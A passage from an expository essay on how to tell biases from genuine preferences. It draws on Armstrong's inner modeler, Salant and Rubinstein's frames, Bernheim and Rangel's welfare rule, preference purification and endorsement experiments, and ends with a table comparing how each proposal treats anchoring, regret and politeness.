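Armstrong supposes that the viewer's mind has two parts, an inner modeler that describes the situation and an assessor that prices things. Both parts receive the film and the question. The inner modeler picks out the key facts, sends them to the assessor, and announces the price that the assessor returns. After the wheel film, the inner modeler sends only the question of what the bar is worth, but the number still affects the price because the assessor has seen the film too. After the nuts film, the inner modeler also sends whether the bar has nuts.

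To decide from this diagram which effects are preferences, Armstrong adds the normative assumption that facts the inner modeler doesn't send are irrelevant to what the viewer values. Under this assumption, the wheel's effect is a bias, while the nuts' effect is probably a preference.

Armstrong also describes a reversed agent, which announces the same prices but sends different facts.

| | Facts sent after the wheel film | Facts sent after the nuts film | Bias | Probable preference |
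|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like agent | The question | The question and whether the bar has nuts | Wheel | Nuts |
| Reversed agent | The question and the number | The question | Nuts | Wheel |

Armstrong accepts the verdict for the reversed agent but adds that he wouldn't call that agent human. Both agents behave identically, so the verdict depends heavily on their internal workings.

The normative assumption works well for the wheel, but it is too strict in general. Suppose a diner enjoys her meals more in quiet restaurants without noticing why. She never considers the noise level, so the assumption would classify her response to it as a bias. A friend who wanted her to enjoy dinner would still book somewhere quiet. People can also consider a fact and wish they hadn't, like a manager who catches herself marking down an applicant for his accent.

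### Looking for the message

Researchers can't observe Armstrong's two parts directly, but some evidence about how people decide bears on them. Eye-tracking shows which information someone looks at, and people can describe their thoughts aloud as they choose. Neither is conclusive, since a shopper can look at a number without treating it as a reason, and can invent a reason afterwards. Changing what she believes about the number would be more informative. If she offers £3 because she takes the number for a hint about quality, she should lower her offer on learning that it came from a wheel. If she already knows that and the number still affects her offer, it probably isn't doing so by changing her beliefs about the chocolate.

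Engineers can intervene more directly in an AI system. Suppose they find the internal signals that a shopping assistant uses to describe a product, and these signals are the same whether the assistant has just seen a high number or a low one. If the assistant still offers different prices, the number must be affecting the price by another route. The engineers could then block that route and see whether the difference disappears.

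The experiment would show how the number affects the price, but the engineers would still have to decide which signals count as the assistant's description of the product. Armstrong's diagram has labels, and he assumes that they mean what they seem to mean. A neural network has no such labels, and an engineer who mistook the price-setting part for the part that describes the product could reach the opposite conclusion.

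### Choices that survive every frame

Some economists try to avoid questions about the mind by recording the circumstances of each choice separately from the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the menu and f is the frame. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or the option a website preselects.

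The definition assumes that someone has already decided what is relevant. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating every circumstance as a frame, and give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. Her identity isn't a frame, because matching the same man with a different woman is a different outcome. In Armstrong's example, the number on the wheel is a frame and the nuts are not, but the method doesn't establish either point.

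Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use this kind of data to judge what is better for people. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the menu and the frame. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, they defend the rule by arguing that it respects choices directly, without unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them.

Suppose the shopper who offers £1 or £3 can buy the bar at a fixed price. At 50p she buys it whichever number she has seen, so the rule ranks buying above not buying. At £5 she never buys it, so the ranking is reversed. At £2 her choice depends on the wheel, and the rule gives no ranking.

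The gaps can affect many people. Suppose 40 percent of a website's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do so when they have to opt out. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 40 percent would share under both policies, 35 percent would refuse under both, and 25 percent would accept the default, so the rule doesn't determine whether sharing or refusing is better for them.

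The ranking can't contain a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, the person could never choose any of them from a menu of all three, but she has to choose something. Suppose Maurice picks Rome when all three holidays are available. Rome then ranks above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home. Rome and home remain unranked relative to each other, because he chooses home when only those two are on offer. His dislike of looking cowardly would explain this choice, but the rule can't account for it because it treats home as a single outcome.

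The rule can also leave out a preference that someone has. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a person takes the first option on a list that is good enough. Suppose a canteen customer rates soup at 8, salad at 6 and porridge at 3, and accepts anything above 5. She takes soup or salad, whichever comes first, and never takes porridge if either is available. The rule ranks both dishes above porridge but doesn't rank soup above salad.

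### Which frames should count?

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude some choices, such as those made by someone who misunderstood her options. This can close gaps, but the analyst must decide which frames are admissible. She could rely on choices people make when the options are easy to compare. In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox formally define a transparent presentation, and an experiment on risky choices confirmed most of their predictions about how presentation affects choices. An analyst who counted only choices made under transparent presentations would be assuming that those choices serve people better.

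Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, object that a frame can affect someone's welfare even if she doesn't control it when she chooses. For example, a diner may enjoy soup more because the menu recommends it. If so, a description of the outcome that omits the recommendation leaves out something that affects her enjoyment.

The menu itself can affect welfare in ways that choices don't reveal. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes someone who picks candy over an apple but would be happiest if only the apple were available. She might never remove the candy herself, because doing so would make her feel weak.

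The same problem affects politeness. A guest may take the small apple because she enjoys being considerate, or only to avoid guilt. If she enjoys being considerate, her host does her a favor by letting her choose. If she only wants to avoid guilt, she would be happier if he handed her the big one. Her choices look the same in both cases, so Kőszegi and Rabin suggest using measures of happiness to help distinguish such possibilities. But they point out that if someone always picks x over y, no data can show whether she would have been happier picking y from the same menu. We can only compare her happiness when she chooses from that menu with her happiness when y is the only option.

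### Is there a chooser underneath?

Other economists try to work out what a person would choose without her biases, an approach that critics call preference purification. Salant and Siegel's *Contracts with Framing* assumes that each buyer has a true willingness to pay, and that a seller's framing can temporarily make her willing to pay more. In the model, buyers who paid more than their true willingness to pay return the product once the effect wears off. If our shopper paid £3 for the chocolate and asked for a refund the next morning, that would be evidence that the wheel had misled her.

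Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) question this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what she does. They imagine someone with perfect reasoning, memory and self-control who wants cake more when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. It is hard to say what mistake she has made, because no amount of reasoning can tell her how strongly to want cake. Correcting all of a person's errors might therefore leave her with preferences that still depend on how the food is displayed.

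This objection is strong when the frame changes a desire, but weaker when it changes a belief, as with the bettor who thinks tails is due, because she can be wrong about the coin. Anchoring may involve both. The shopper would be wrong to think the wheel measures quality, but correcting her wouldn't necessarily reveal an exact price she had in mind all along. She may think only that the bar is worth somewhere between £1 and £3. The gap in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking would then describe her correctly.

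### Letting people correct themselves

When a person's choices are inconsistent, we can show her the inconsistency and ask what she wants to change, rather than decide for her which choice is the mistake. Leonard Savage revised his own answer to the Allais problem this way, but other people don't always agree with him. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave the problem to 29 students, and about three in five chose the answers that violate expected utility. After the students read an argument for each side, slightly more of them chose those answers.

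In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favorable to Savage. They asked people which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change either the choices or the rule. Many people revised their choices to fit the rule.

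The studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for their different results is that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had already endorsed the rules, while Slovic and Tversky's subjects read a case against the axiom. If so, the way an experimenter presents an inconsistency is another frame that can affect people's answers. Someone may also give up a real preference because she can't defend it, or keep a mistake because she doesn't want to admit it. Endorsement is still better evidence of someone's preferences than her original choices alone, especially if it lasts and doesn't depend on who is asking.

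### Anchoring, regret and politeness

The table shows how each proposal would probably treat the three cases, and what the modeler has to decide for herself.

| Proposal | Anchoring | Regret | Politeness | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broome's justifiers | Bias | Preference, if regret makes the outcome worse | Preference | What makes an outcome better or worse |
| Dreier's imaginary choices | Bias, unless she cares about the number | Preference, if her answers are consistent | Preference, if her answers are consistent | Any sincere and consistent concern counts |
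| Pettit's properties | Bias, if the number isn't a property she wants | Preference, if she wants to avoid regret | Preference | Which motives count as reasons |
| Mamou's complete description | Depends on the description | Depends on the description | Depends on the description | Which description to accept |
| Armstrong's inner modeler | Bias, if it doesn't send the number | Probable preference, if it sends the prospect of regret | Probable preference, if it sends the friend's interests | Facts it doesn't send can't matter |
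| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | No ranking between £1 and £3 | Both of her choices stand | No ranking where manners reverse the choice | Which frames and outcomes to distinguish |
| Preference purification | Bias | Depends on whether regret counts as an error | Preference | What counts as an error |
| Endorsement | She would probably disown it | People disagree | She would probably endorse it | Reflection has authority over impulse |

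Bernheim and Rangel's rule accepts the gambler's choices in the Allais problem because she never reverses either. The choices conflict only if we also require her to maximize expected utility over amounts of money.

For the gambler, an adviser could combine Dreier's method with endorsement. To find out whether she was trying to avoid regret, he could ask what she would want him to choose for her if she never learned what he had turned down. If she still wanted the certain million, he could show her the numbered tickets that changed Savage's mind and ask again.
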